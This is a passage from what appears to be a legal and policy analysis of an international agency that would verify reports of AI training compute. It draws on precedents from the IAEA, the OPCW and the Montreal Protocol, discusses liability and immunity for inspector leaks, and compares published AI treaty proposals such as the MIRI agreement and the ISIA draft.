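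The IAEA board needed a separate resolution to report Iran's breach to the Security Council, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, and it put off that step three times. In November 2025 it passed a milder resolution by 19 votes to three, with 12 abstentions. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume, as Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports. In June 2026 the board voted 21 to three, with 10 abstentions, to order Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026).

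The board reported Iran on 9 September 2026. Twenty-three members voted in favour and eight abstained, while Russia, China and Niger voted against. Almost 15 months had passed since the original finding, enough time for the firm in the example to complete five consecutive 90-day runs.

The report has had little effect so far. The Security Council met to discuss it on 27 October, over Russian and Chinese objections, according to the Iranian newspaper Kayhan. The vote to meet was 11 to two with two abstentions, and the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes. It does apply to sanctions, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). France, Germany and the United Kingdom had already moved in August 2025 to bring back the UN's earlier sanctions on Iran. Russia and China say those sanctions have lapsed, and they have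 blocked every meeting of the committee that should oversee the sanctions, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

The same procedure had more effect twenty years earlier. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to three, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted in favour. The Council then ordered Iran to halt enrichment and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused. The sanctions probably helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted tighter limits and closer inspection until the United States withdrew in 2018.

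A referral therefore depends on the permanent members. If State A were the United States or China, it could veto any sanctions against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when the Council acts under Chapter VII.

Iran also has a defence that the Agency should expect to hear. Its ambassador said the continuing war made safe access to the sites "materially impossible", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). An American diplomat replied that IAEA inspectors had worked in Ukraine throughout a worse war. International law excuses a state when events outside its control make a duty impossible to perform. But a war that keeps inspectors out of a building doesn't necessarily stop a government from reporting what it knows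 about the contents. The Agency's treaty should treat the duty to declare and the duty to admit inspectors separately, so an excuse for one doesn't automatically excuse the other.

### Syria's suspended vote

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under Western pressure over alleged poison gas attacks. Inspectors later verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it had declared, according to the OPCW (2026). But Syria's declaration was far from complete. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that the OPCW came to suspect Syria had about 100 sites beyond the 26 locations where it had admitted keeping chemical weapons.

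The OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) describes how the members came to penalise Syria. In April 2020 the organisation's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. That July the executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. The director-general reported in October that Syria had done none of this.

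On 21 April 2021 the conference of all members suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the council and hold office. The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to DW. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) notes that the organisation had never suspended a member's rights before. According to the United Nations, Russia complained in the Security Council that the decision broke a long practice of consensus.

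*The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) explains that Syria stayed a member, had to go on admitting inspectors and could still attend meetings. Keeping Syria as a member was sensible, because expulsion would have released it from the duties it was breaking. But losing its vote in The Hague was a very small penalty for a government fighting a civil war.

In November 2023 the members went further and used a clause on collective measures for the first time. They recommended that governments stop certain chemicals, equipment and technology from reaching Syria (OPCW, 2023). The recommendation had effect only through each country's own laws. More serious measures would have needed the Security Council, where Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over Syria's chemical weapons in February 2017.

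None of this made President Assad's government complete its declaration. Rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, and the new authorities opened sites and archives to the inspectors. In May 2026 the organisation announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

The executive council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, although 19 of the inspectors' 26 open questions remained unresolved. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every measure first, so the conference passed a new decision in November 2025 that let the council take account of progress. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) states that this decision sets no precedent. The Agency's treaty could avoid the need for such a decision by letting the board restore rights in stages.

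Losing a vote would hurt more in the Agency than it did in the chemical weapons body if the founders adopt an adjustment procedure like the Montreal Protocol's. State A would still have to follow a lower reporting threshold, but could no longer help to block it. With six host countries, a change needs four of their votes, but if State A lost its vote, three of the remaining five would be enough.

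### Help before punishment in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol's non-compliance procedure covers cases in which a country is unable to comply. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure (1998)*, a party with concerns about another party writes to the secretariat with supporting information, and the secretariat must send the other party a copy within two weeks. A party can also report its own failure to comply. A committee of ten parties looks for an amicable solution, and all the parties decide what to do at their annual meeting.

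The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* starts with assistance, such as money, training and help collecting data. The next measure is issuing cautions, followed by suspending rights under the protocol, including the rights to trade in the chemicals and receive funding.

Russia was the hardest early case. In 1995 it and four other eastern European countries warned that they could not stop making or using the main ozone-destroying chemicals by January 1996, as the Montreal Protocol required. In December 1995 the parties made international funding for Russia conditional on a phase-out plan and regular data, and restricted its exports of the chemicals. They adopted the decision over Russia's objection, without a recorded vote. Russia closed the factories that made the chemicals in December 2000, almost five years late, after ten donor governments paid towards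 the cost.

That was a better result than the other two procedures produced, but Russia had admitted the problem and wanted the money. The procedure was much less useful against secret cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical whose reported production was close to zero, had been rising since about 2012. A year later, researchers used air samples from Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal ones, and emissions fell quickly. The parties never formally found China in breach, and the outside measurements seem to have achieved more than the committee.

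An Agency could offer assistance to a member that files late because its ministry has no engineers. State A does not need that help, because its regulator is competent and the firm lied. The CFC-11 case suggests that credible outside evidence, such as power data or chip records, might prompt State A to act before the board makes a finding.

### What other members may do

Under general international law, a state injured by another state's breach may suspend some of its obligations towards that state. The response must be proportionate and can't involve force. However, a false FLOP total may not injure any particular country, and lawyers disagree about whether uninjured states may respond in this way. The Agency's treaty should therefore list the measures that members may take after a finding.

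The obvious response is to stop supplying AI chips. When developing countries fell behind on their ozone targets, the parties routinely warned them that exporters might have to stop supplying ozone-depleting chemicals. A similar warning from the chip-producing members would matter to almost any country except the main producers. The Vienna Convention also allows the other members, by unanimous agreement, to suspend the whole treaty for State A after a serious breach. That would be self-defeating, since State A would no longer have to report anything.

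### Why a fine would come from a state

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system for preventing very large training runs. After a violation, regulators would seize illicit chips or fine data centres. An international body could hardly do either without a government's help. A fine requires a law that binds the firm, a procedure in which the firm can defend itself, and officials who can take the money if the firm won't pay, all of which State A has.

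Security Council sanctions work in much the same way. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the IAEA only supplies information and that each UN member carries out sanctions at the national level.

A few international bodies can fine companies. The International Seabed Authority can impose monetary penalties on a mining contractor, but only because the company accepted the Authority's rules when it signed its contract, and the company can go to court before it pays. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the provider refuses to pay, national authorities collect the money.

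National penalties may be too small to deter a frontier developer. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, which is minor next to a training run that costs hundreds of millions. State A may also be reluctant to punish a company it regards as a national asset. The treaty should require penalties in proportion to the firm's turnover and oblige members to report the penalties they impose to the Agency. If State A only warned the firm, the board could treat that as a breach by State A itself.

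### When an inspector leaks

Suppose now that the firm reported honestly, but an inspector visiting State B copies its training schedule and chip cluster design and sells them to a competitor. The firm estimates its loss at $500 million.

The Agency can dismiss the inspector. It may also have to waive her immunity before State B can prosecute her, because officials of international organisations are normally immune from national courts for their official acts. Selling secrets is almost certainly not an official act, but she learned them through her official work, and a waiver would prevent a dispute over whether she is immune. She won't have $500 million, so the firm will want the Agency to pay.

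Two existing treaties differ on whether an international body is liable for leaks by its staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on confidentiality exempts the organisation from liability. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the Seabed Authority must pay for the actual damage its wrongful acts cause, including leaks of industrial secrets by its employees. A mining company can also have the employee brought before a tribunal, which may recommend dismissal.

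Under the chemical weapons rule, the firm would have to claim from a government, as the American act of 1998 allows. Few other countries allow such claims, so an Agency that asks for more sensitive information than the chemical inspectors do should accept liability itself.

### Immunity and *Jam*

Even if an international organisation is liable, it usually has immunity from suit, which means that a national court must dismiss a claim against it without deciding whether the claim is justified. States grant this immunity so that no one country's courts can control an organisation that belongs to many countries. Without it, State B's courts could freeze the Agency's accounts just before an inspection.

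*Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) limited the immunity of international organizations under American law. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. Farmers and fishermen, including Budha Ismail Jam, sued the corporation in Washington, where it has its headquarters, saying that the plant had polluted their land and water.

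A 1945 American statute gives international organisations "the same immunity" as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity then, but since 1976 they have had none for their commercial activities. The Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that international organisations have the immunity foreign governments have now. Justice Breyer dissented, partly because he feared that lawsuits would hamper organisations doing public work.

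Jam and his neighbours still lost. In 2021 an appeals court found that their claim was based mainly on events in India rather than on commercial activity in the United States, so the corporation remained immune.

The decision would help the firm even less. An activity is commercial if private parties do it in the market, such as borrowing money or buying computers. Inspecting a data centre under a treaty is closer to a regulator's work. American law has another exception for some injuries and property losses inside the country, but it excludes claims for deceit and interference with contracts. The Agency would argue that the leak came under one of these exclusions.

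The justices also noted that an organisation's founding treaty can set a different level of immunity. The UN's immunity, for example, is much broader. The Agency's founders could therefore waive immunity for contracts and leaks while keeping it for decisions about inspections.

### *Waite and Kennedy*

European courts consider what other remedies the claimant could have pursued. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were computer programmers who worked at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt, Germany, through outside companies. When the work ended in 1990, they claimed that German employment law had made them employees of the agency. The German courts dismissed the case because the agency was immune.

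In February 1999 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously against two men whom outside companies had supplied to the European Space Agency. It held that Germany had not violated their right of access to a court. The judges found that the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. They could have gone to the agency's appeals board, and perhaps also have sued the companies that had supplied them.

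Some national judges have gone further. In 2009 Belgium's highest court refused immunity to the Western European Union, a defence organisation, in a dispute with an employee, because its internal appeals body was not independent enough. But in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the UN was immune from a claim by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, although they had no other way to bring it against the UN. That case concerned a military mission under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the ruling may not protect an organisation that does more ordinary work.

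If State B were a European country and the Agency offered the firm no remedy, State B's judges might refuse to recognise the Agency's immunity, or the firm might complain to the European Court of Human Rights that State B had denied it access to a court. The United States and China are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the Agency would not face this pressure to offer a remedy there.

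### Whether the Agency or its members must pay

Immunity determines only which courts can hear a claim, not whether the organisation has done wrong. Under the International Law Commission's 2011 articles, an organisation does wrong when an act that counts as its own breaches one of its international obligations. Its staff's acts count as its own when they act in an official capacity and within the organisation's general functions, even if they disobey instructions.

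The Agency would clearly be responsible if an inspector sent the firm's file to the wrong government by mistake. Its responsibility for the sale to a competitor is less clear, because the inspector who sold the file was acting for herself. State B could argue that the Agency broke its own duty to protect the data by letting her carry it out of the building. That argument would be stronger if the treaty specified precautions, such as two inspectors for each set of records.

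Under the articles, the Agency would owe reparation, which normally means compensation when the damage can't be undone. But the treaty's duty of confidentiality is probably owed to the member states. Unless the treaty also gives companies rights, the firm would need its own government, State A, to make the claim, and State A might prefer to avoid a dispute with the inspectors. The articles are also not a treaty, and states and courts have had few occasions to apply them.

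Members are not normally liable just because they belong to the organisation. Under the 2011 articles, a member is responsible only if it accepted responsibility towards the injured party or led that party to rely on it. Further rules apply to states that misuse an organisation. If State B's intelligence service had recruited the inspector, State B would be responsible for its own part in the theft.

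In 1989 the House of Lords held that the member states of the International Tin Council did not owe the Council's debts. The members then offered the creditors a settlement, and in 1990 the creditors accepted about £182 million, much less than they had claimed. Many founding treaties, including the International Finance Corporation's, expressly exclude members' liability.

Members of the Agency would surely insist on the same clause, but the Agency would have few assets of its own. The OPCW, for comparison, runs on less than about €100 million a year, and a single $500 million award would bankrupt a body of that size. The treaty should therefore oblige members to cover awards through their contributions, up to a stated limit. Otherwise, a firm owed compensation could collect only what the Agency had in its account.

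### Remedies for a firm

An internal review panel is the easiest remedy to set up. In the *Jam* case, the International Finance Corporation's own compliance office found that the corporation had failed to supervise the project properly. But the office couldn't order it to pay compensation, and the villagers went to court because the corporation's management had not fixed the problems. A panel can investigate a leak quickly, but a firm that has lost $500 million will want compensation as well as a report.

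Arbitrators can issue a binding award in private, which would suit a company that doesn't want to describe its stolen secrets in open court. The Agency would have to agree to arbitration in the treaty or in a contract with the company. Even then, the company might struggle to collect the award, because an organisation's property often has immunity from seizure as well.

A claims fund would pay without a long dispute about fault. Since the 1970s, international funds have compensated victims of tanker oil spills for losses beyond what the shipowner's insurance covers. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance these funds. Developers and data centre operators could contribute to a similar fund in proportion to the compute they declare. A firm claiming for a leak would still have to show that it came from the Agency and not from the firm's own staff, which would be difficult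 unless the Agency kept a record of everyone who had opened each file.

A standing tribunal could work like the Seabed Disputes Chamber, where mining contractors can bring claims against the Seabed Authority over their contracts and over damage caused by its wrongful acts. The judges can't annul the Authority's rules or replace its decisions with their own where it has discretion.

| Remedy | Can it order payment? | Can it stop an unjustified inspection? | Main weakness |
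|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review panel | No | Only if the board follows its advice | Depends on the body it criticises |
| Arbitration | Yes | Possibly, if the agreement allows it | Needs the Agency's prior consent |
| Claims fund | Pays up to a cap | No | The cap may be far below the loss |
| Standing tribunal | Yes | Yes, if the treaty gives it that power | Expensive for a small number of cases |

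Compensation is a poor remedy for an abuse of power. Suppose the board votes to inspect the firm's data centre with no real evidence, because several governments want to disrupt the firm's next AI model. Under the model mandate clause, State B could take the matter to the tribunal but the firm could not, and State B might be one of the governments behind the vote. The treaty should let firms go to the tribunal to claim for losses from a leak or to challenge an inspection ordered without reasonable grounds. A single judge could decide within a day or two whether an inspection must wait, so that a firm could not use a challenge to gain time to delete records.

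A small fund would also be useful because it could settle modest claims without a hearing, leaving the large ones to the tribunal.

### The objection that nobody can hold the Agency to account

Critics could say that the Agency would still be dangerous. It would hold secrets from every frontier developer, and no national court could order it to open its files. An ordinary company that lost such data would face lawsuits and regulators.

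The UN's record supports this objection. In 2010 sewage from a UN peacekeepers' camp brought cholera to Haiti, and about 10,000 people died. The UN rejected the victims' claims as "not receivable", and American courts dismissed their lawsuit in 2016 because the UN was immune. The Secretary-General apologised that December and asked governments for $400 million, but they gave only a small part of it.

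In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN commission inspecting Iraq's weapons to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Many of the commission's experts were on loan from governments. Its replacement employed inspectors directly, which made divided loyalties less likely but could not rule them out.

Defenders reply that immunity protects the Agency from governments more than from victims. Without it, rival states could use friendly judges to harass inspectors or extract the secrets that the critics want to protect. Defenders can propose that the Agency employ its own inspectors, give an outside auditor access to its computer logs, and delete records once a check is complete. The director-general should also have a duty to waive an inspector's immunity when it would obstruct justice, as the Secretary-General already has for UN officials.

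The defenders are right about national courts, but their argument supports immunity only if the injured firm can bring its claim elsewhere, which the victims in Haiti could not. The Agency could answer most of the objection by keeping its immunity and accepting a tribunal's binding awards. No award can make a stolen training method secret again, though, so developers will probably care more about how much information leaves their buildings than about the tribunal.

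## The treaty proposals compared

The Agency would only receive and check declarations. Most published proposals go further and give an international body, or a few governments, some power over who may train a large model. Each of these designs still needs some kind of reporting system, because nobody can stop a training run without knowing about it.

Five designs are detailed enough to compare with the law in the earlier sections. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency backed by a Secure Chips Agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues describe a "pause button" for large training runs. The last two are closely related drafts that would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. One comes from the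 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, and the other would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA).

### From 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals published since 2023. Most start from a compute threshold, generally lower than those in existing laws. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil chose 10²¹ FLOP for their global compute cap, while the campaign group PauseAI chose 10²⁵. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The table shows how soon the example run, which performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, would reach each threshold.

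| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | Time for the example run to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 25 seconds |
| 10²² | MIRI agreement and ISIA draft, for reporting | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ | Bilge, for the joint laboratory | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI agreement and ISIA draft, for the ban; Trager and colleagues | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; the EU's AI Act | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | The three American states; the Agency | 29 days |

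A lower threshold would require a much larger organisation. An agency would deal with a handful of companies at 10²⁶ FLOP, but at 10²² it would also hear from universities and start-ups, because 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do that much training in about a week. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give that estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains the MIRI agreement. They set the agreement's thresholds low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will make the permitted runs more powerful. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

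Thresholds this low would also need frequent revision. Miotti and Wasil propose that member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest a review every couple of months. An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol takes about eight months, so a similar procedure could keep up with yearly reviews but not with the more frequent ones.

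### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the Pope were among those who called for an IAEA for AI. Belfield thought the idea attracted criticism partly because nobody had worked it out in detail, so he set out to do that. His International AI Agency would have the IAEA's double mandate, to spread the benefits of the technology and to keep it safe. It would set standards, monitor whether firms and data centres comply, and help countries gain access to frontier AI. The body that Trager and colleagues propose would instead certify countries.

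Belfield expects the agency to develop in five phases. National AI institutes would test new models, then pool their methods through the existing network, while governments agreed on safeguards at summits. Monitoring would begin with trials of remote cryptographic monitoring and simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Inspections of data centres would come last. The IAEA's safeguards were also limited at first, covering only research reactors and small power reactors.

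The network of institutes would still need a founding instrument before it could sign an inspection agreement with State B. The double mandate is harder to judge. Sharing benefits would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join, and a broad purpose would support more implied powers. But the agency would have to both promote and police the industry, and some governments would worry about where its powers ended. A body that only checked compute reports wouldn't need the benefit-sharing mandate, though it might have fewer members without it.

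The sanction would come from the Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import advanced chips only if the International AI Agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Belfield would begin with a unique identity number for each chip and a registry, then add records of every transfer, random audits and security features inside the chips. In the example, State C would have to accept the agency's standards or lose its supply of new chips. The countries that make the chips could impose this sanction without the Security Council, but it would have little effect if they used it against one another.

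### The conditional treaty and the pause button

The conditional treaty would let developers exceed its compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's management and information security. An international network of AI institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

The existing network could not give such an order. Members could solve this fairly easily by requiring each institute to issue the order under its own country's law, but a government might then overrule its institute to protect a national company.

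The evidence for a pause would be a bigger problem, because State A could dispute a judgement of "unacceptable risk" more easily than a measurement showing that a run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests of dangerous abilities are immature, and cite Britain's AI Security Institute, which says its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model probably can't help anyone make a weapon if it fails a test of biological knowledge, but may not be able to even if it passes. Miotti and Wasil would therefore make developers prove that a model is safe. When the evidence is this weak, the side that has to prove its case will usually lose, so the treaty would have to specify which side has the burden of proof.

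The pause button proposal relies more on hardware and supply chains. Al Ramiah and colleagues would build tamper-proof FLOP caps into chips, require licences to keep chips running, track components and users, and limit production. With a working cap, no inspector would have to reach the data centre in time to stop a training run. But no such chip exists yet, and somebody would have to issue the licences. An international body that could withhold them could stop a training run, and its treaty would have to grant that power expressly. The proposal leaves this open because it is a framework, not a treaty text.

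### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with stricter rules. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train existing models, because many of those models are already public and governments can't recall them. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval. FLOP are counted either as 16-bit equivalents or in the number format the chips used, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer can't lower the total by switching formats. The Agency could copy this counting rule.

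The chip register in Article V comes closest to what the Agency would do. Within 120 days, each member must list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, including its location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect. Members update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips stay on the list until someone certifies their destruction. The register would show the chips used in the example run but not the run itself, which lasts 90 days and could take place entirely between two updates.

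The limit of 16 chips is ambitious. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. An agency with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could register only much larger sites. A site with 1,000 of the chips in the running example would need almost eight years to reach that total, so a register that began at 1,000 chips would miss little unless a firm linked dozens of small sites.

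An Executive Council governs the agreement and decides by consensus. Its only members at first are the United States and China, and either can also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI and that a small council can act quickly. A training run above 10²² FLOP can begin only after American and Chinese inspectors, both physically present, have approved it in writing. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a modest model for two weeks on 16 H100 chips would need both approvals, and Brazil would have no vote on the rules.

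Consensus also weakens inspections where they matter most. A challenge inspection needs the consent of both council members, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of data centres on their own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this with permanent monitoring of declared sites and by having both countries' intelligence services do their own verification. The technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both governments. If State B were a European country, US and Chinese officials could see its firms' training code and data.

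Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan, the main chip producer, already admits IAEA nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. They suggest a similar special arrangement for chips, which looks like a practical solution for the Agency too.

### The International Superintelligence Agency

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the companion website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has nearly the same thresholds and chip register as the MIRI agreement but would set up a very different organisation, the ISIA, with a conference of all members, a secretariat and a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the council but no veto. The conference would elect the other ten members from across the world's regions.

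A challenge inspection needs eight votes, a majority of the council. The ten elected members could therefore send inspectors into an American data centre even if all five permanent members objected. The host must give access within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council raises the limit. An inspection would be easier to start than under the test-ban treaty, which requires 30 votes out of 51, but harder than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters majority votes to stop it. The inspected state must approve the members of the team, which could cause delay. The draft calls for lists of approved inspectors, but these would reduce the delay only if states had to complete them in advance.

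If waiting would be a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that members must register, and the limits on research. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. If 24 hours of talks produce no consensus, the council decides by a majority of members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to lower a threshold worldwide, compared with the eight needed to inspect a building.

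A fast procedure makes sense for a sudden discovery, but countries would struggle to change their laws in time. In the United States, for example, 30 days is very little time to issue the necessary regulation, even if Congress had authorised emergency rules. Nothing in the text stops the director-general from issuing the same change again when it lapses. The MIRI agreement has the same 30-day power, but either member of its council can end the change by refusing to approve it. If the Agency had an emergency power, its treaty should forbid reissuing the same change and keep every change within the range that parliaments had approved.

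### The proposals and the six tests

| Test | Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Conditional treaty | Pause button | MIRI agreement | ISIA draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | Needs a founding treaty | The existing network has none | No treaty text | No clause in the article on its organs | No clause, but a court could infer it |
| Mandate | Spread benefits, set standards, monitor | Oversee large runs and pause risky ones | Prevent very large runs | Prevent superintelligence | Prevent superintelligence |
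| Rule-making | Standards agreed between governments | Meant to adapt to new research | Left open | Consensus of the United States and China | Council majority, or the director-general for 30 days |
| Reach to firms | National laws, later shared standards | Audits of developers | Chip features, licences, export controls | Members ban and report runs within their jurisdiction | Members ban and report runs within their jurisdiction |
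| Inspection | Remote checks, later data centre visits | Audits | Tracking of chips and users | On-site monitoring; challenge inspections by consensus | On-site monitoring; challenge inspections by eight of 15 votes |
| Sanctions | Loss of chip imports | A pause in development | Seizure of chips, fines | Trade sanctions, and force as a last resort | Trade sanctions, and force as a last resort |

The ISIA draft has some large gaps, and its annotations include a warning that its authors are not well-versed in international law. None of its 15 articles mentions legal personality, but this is the least serious gap. The ISIA would have its own organs, budget and duties, and any member could be outvoted, so a court that followed *Reparation for Injuries* would very probably treat it as a legal person. The status of the "coalition" created by the MIRI agreement is less certain. The coalition consists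 of the parties themselves, and two governments must agree before its council can act, so a court might find that it had no will of its own.

The ISIA draft also has no clauses on domestic legal capacity or immunity. Without these, an inspector who photographed a server hall in State B could be charged with spying, and the ISIA might be unable to sign a lease. The draft also doesn't specify how many states must ratify it. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, a treaty without such a clause enters into force only when every state that negotiated it has agreed to be bound, so a single parliament could delay the system. The council judges breaches, and the draft provides no tribunal to review its decisions and no compensation for a company whose secrets leak.

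Both drafts regulate firms through states. Each state must prevent banned runs by any entity "within its jurisdiction". State A could argue that this does not cover what its firm does in State C. The model mandate clause in the section on powers avoids this argument by covering a firm's runs wherever the chips are.

Many clauses in the MIRI agreement use the present tense (a party "does not develop" superintelligence), whereas the ISIA draft uses "shall not". Diplomats normally use "shall" for legal duties and softer verbs for political promises. Other clauses in the MIRI agreement do use "shall", so a court would probably read the whole text as binding, but the agreement should make this explicit.

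### Force against data centres

If sanctions fail, both drafts would let members take "protective actions". The ISIA draft lists cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, and allows them against countries that never joined or that have left. A false compute report could lead to such actions, because any unauthorised development beyond the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. The example run is 310 times the size of the largest permitted one, so the firm's lie could expose State A to attack.

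The drafts rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is about to happen, but the claim is controversial even for weapons. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Lawyers disagree about whether members can consent in advance to force on their own territory. Members can't consent for State C, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

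The clause could also endanger the rest of the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a fundamental rule that allows no exceptions, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression as one. The convention doesn't let a court strike out only the offending clause in such a case, so a tribunal that found a conflict would have to reject the chip register and the inspections too. Supporters may be right that an agreement without force can't stop a determined government, but that is no reason to put the power to use force in the same treaty as the reporting duties.

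### The US-China talks

At the White House in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety alerts, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.)

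In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly about serious incidents. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had explained who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

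The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision AI makes. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua was less specific, reporting that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carries both accounts. Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards. Asked what these were, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

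None of this creates a duty to report compute. Governments use an incident channel to report problems after they happen, and each apparently decides for itself which are serious enough to mention. Such channels can lead to broader agreements, though slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 and agreed to their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972.

US restrictions on chip sales are the main obstacle. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent confirmed after the meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. This removes the main incentive in Belfield's plan, under which a country earns access to chips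 by accepting oversight. China has little reason to open its data centres if the restrictions will stay in place regardless of what it declares.

### What other governments want

The United States prefers coalitions and voluntary arrangements. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, rests on a declaration from December 2025 whose first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain. The declaration is a political commitment about secure supplies and creates no reporting duty. But the coalition's members hold important parts of the chip supply chain, so they could apply something like the Secure Chips Agreement.

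China supports a global organisation, at least in principle, and founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. But that body has no inspectors, so China's membership doesn't show that Beijing would let international inspectors check Chinese developers.

France has come closer than either to asking for binding rules. Belfield notes that its national AI commission recommended a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. Twenty-two leaders sought something similar in September 2026, when they called for UN members to explore an institution for standards and verification. Most of these governments have few frontier developers to regulate, so binding rules would constrain them less than they would constrain the United States or China.

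### Could governments agree to a binding body?

Sceptics can point out that the two most important governments have not even defined minimal safeguards. The founders of the IAEA had seen nuclear weapons destroy two cities, while experts still disagree about whether AI could cause comparable destruction. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

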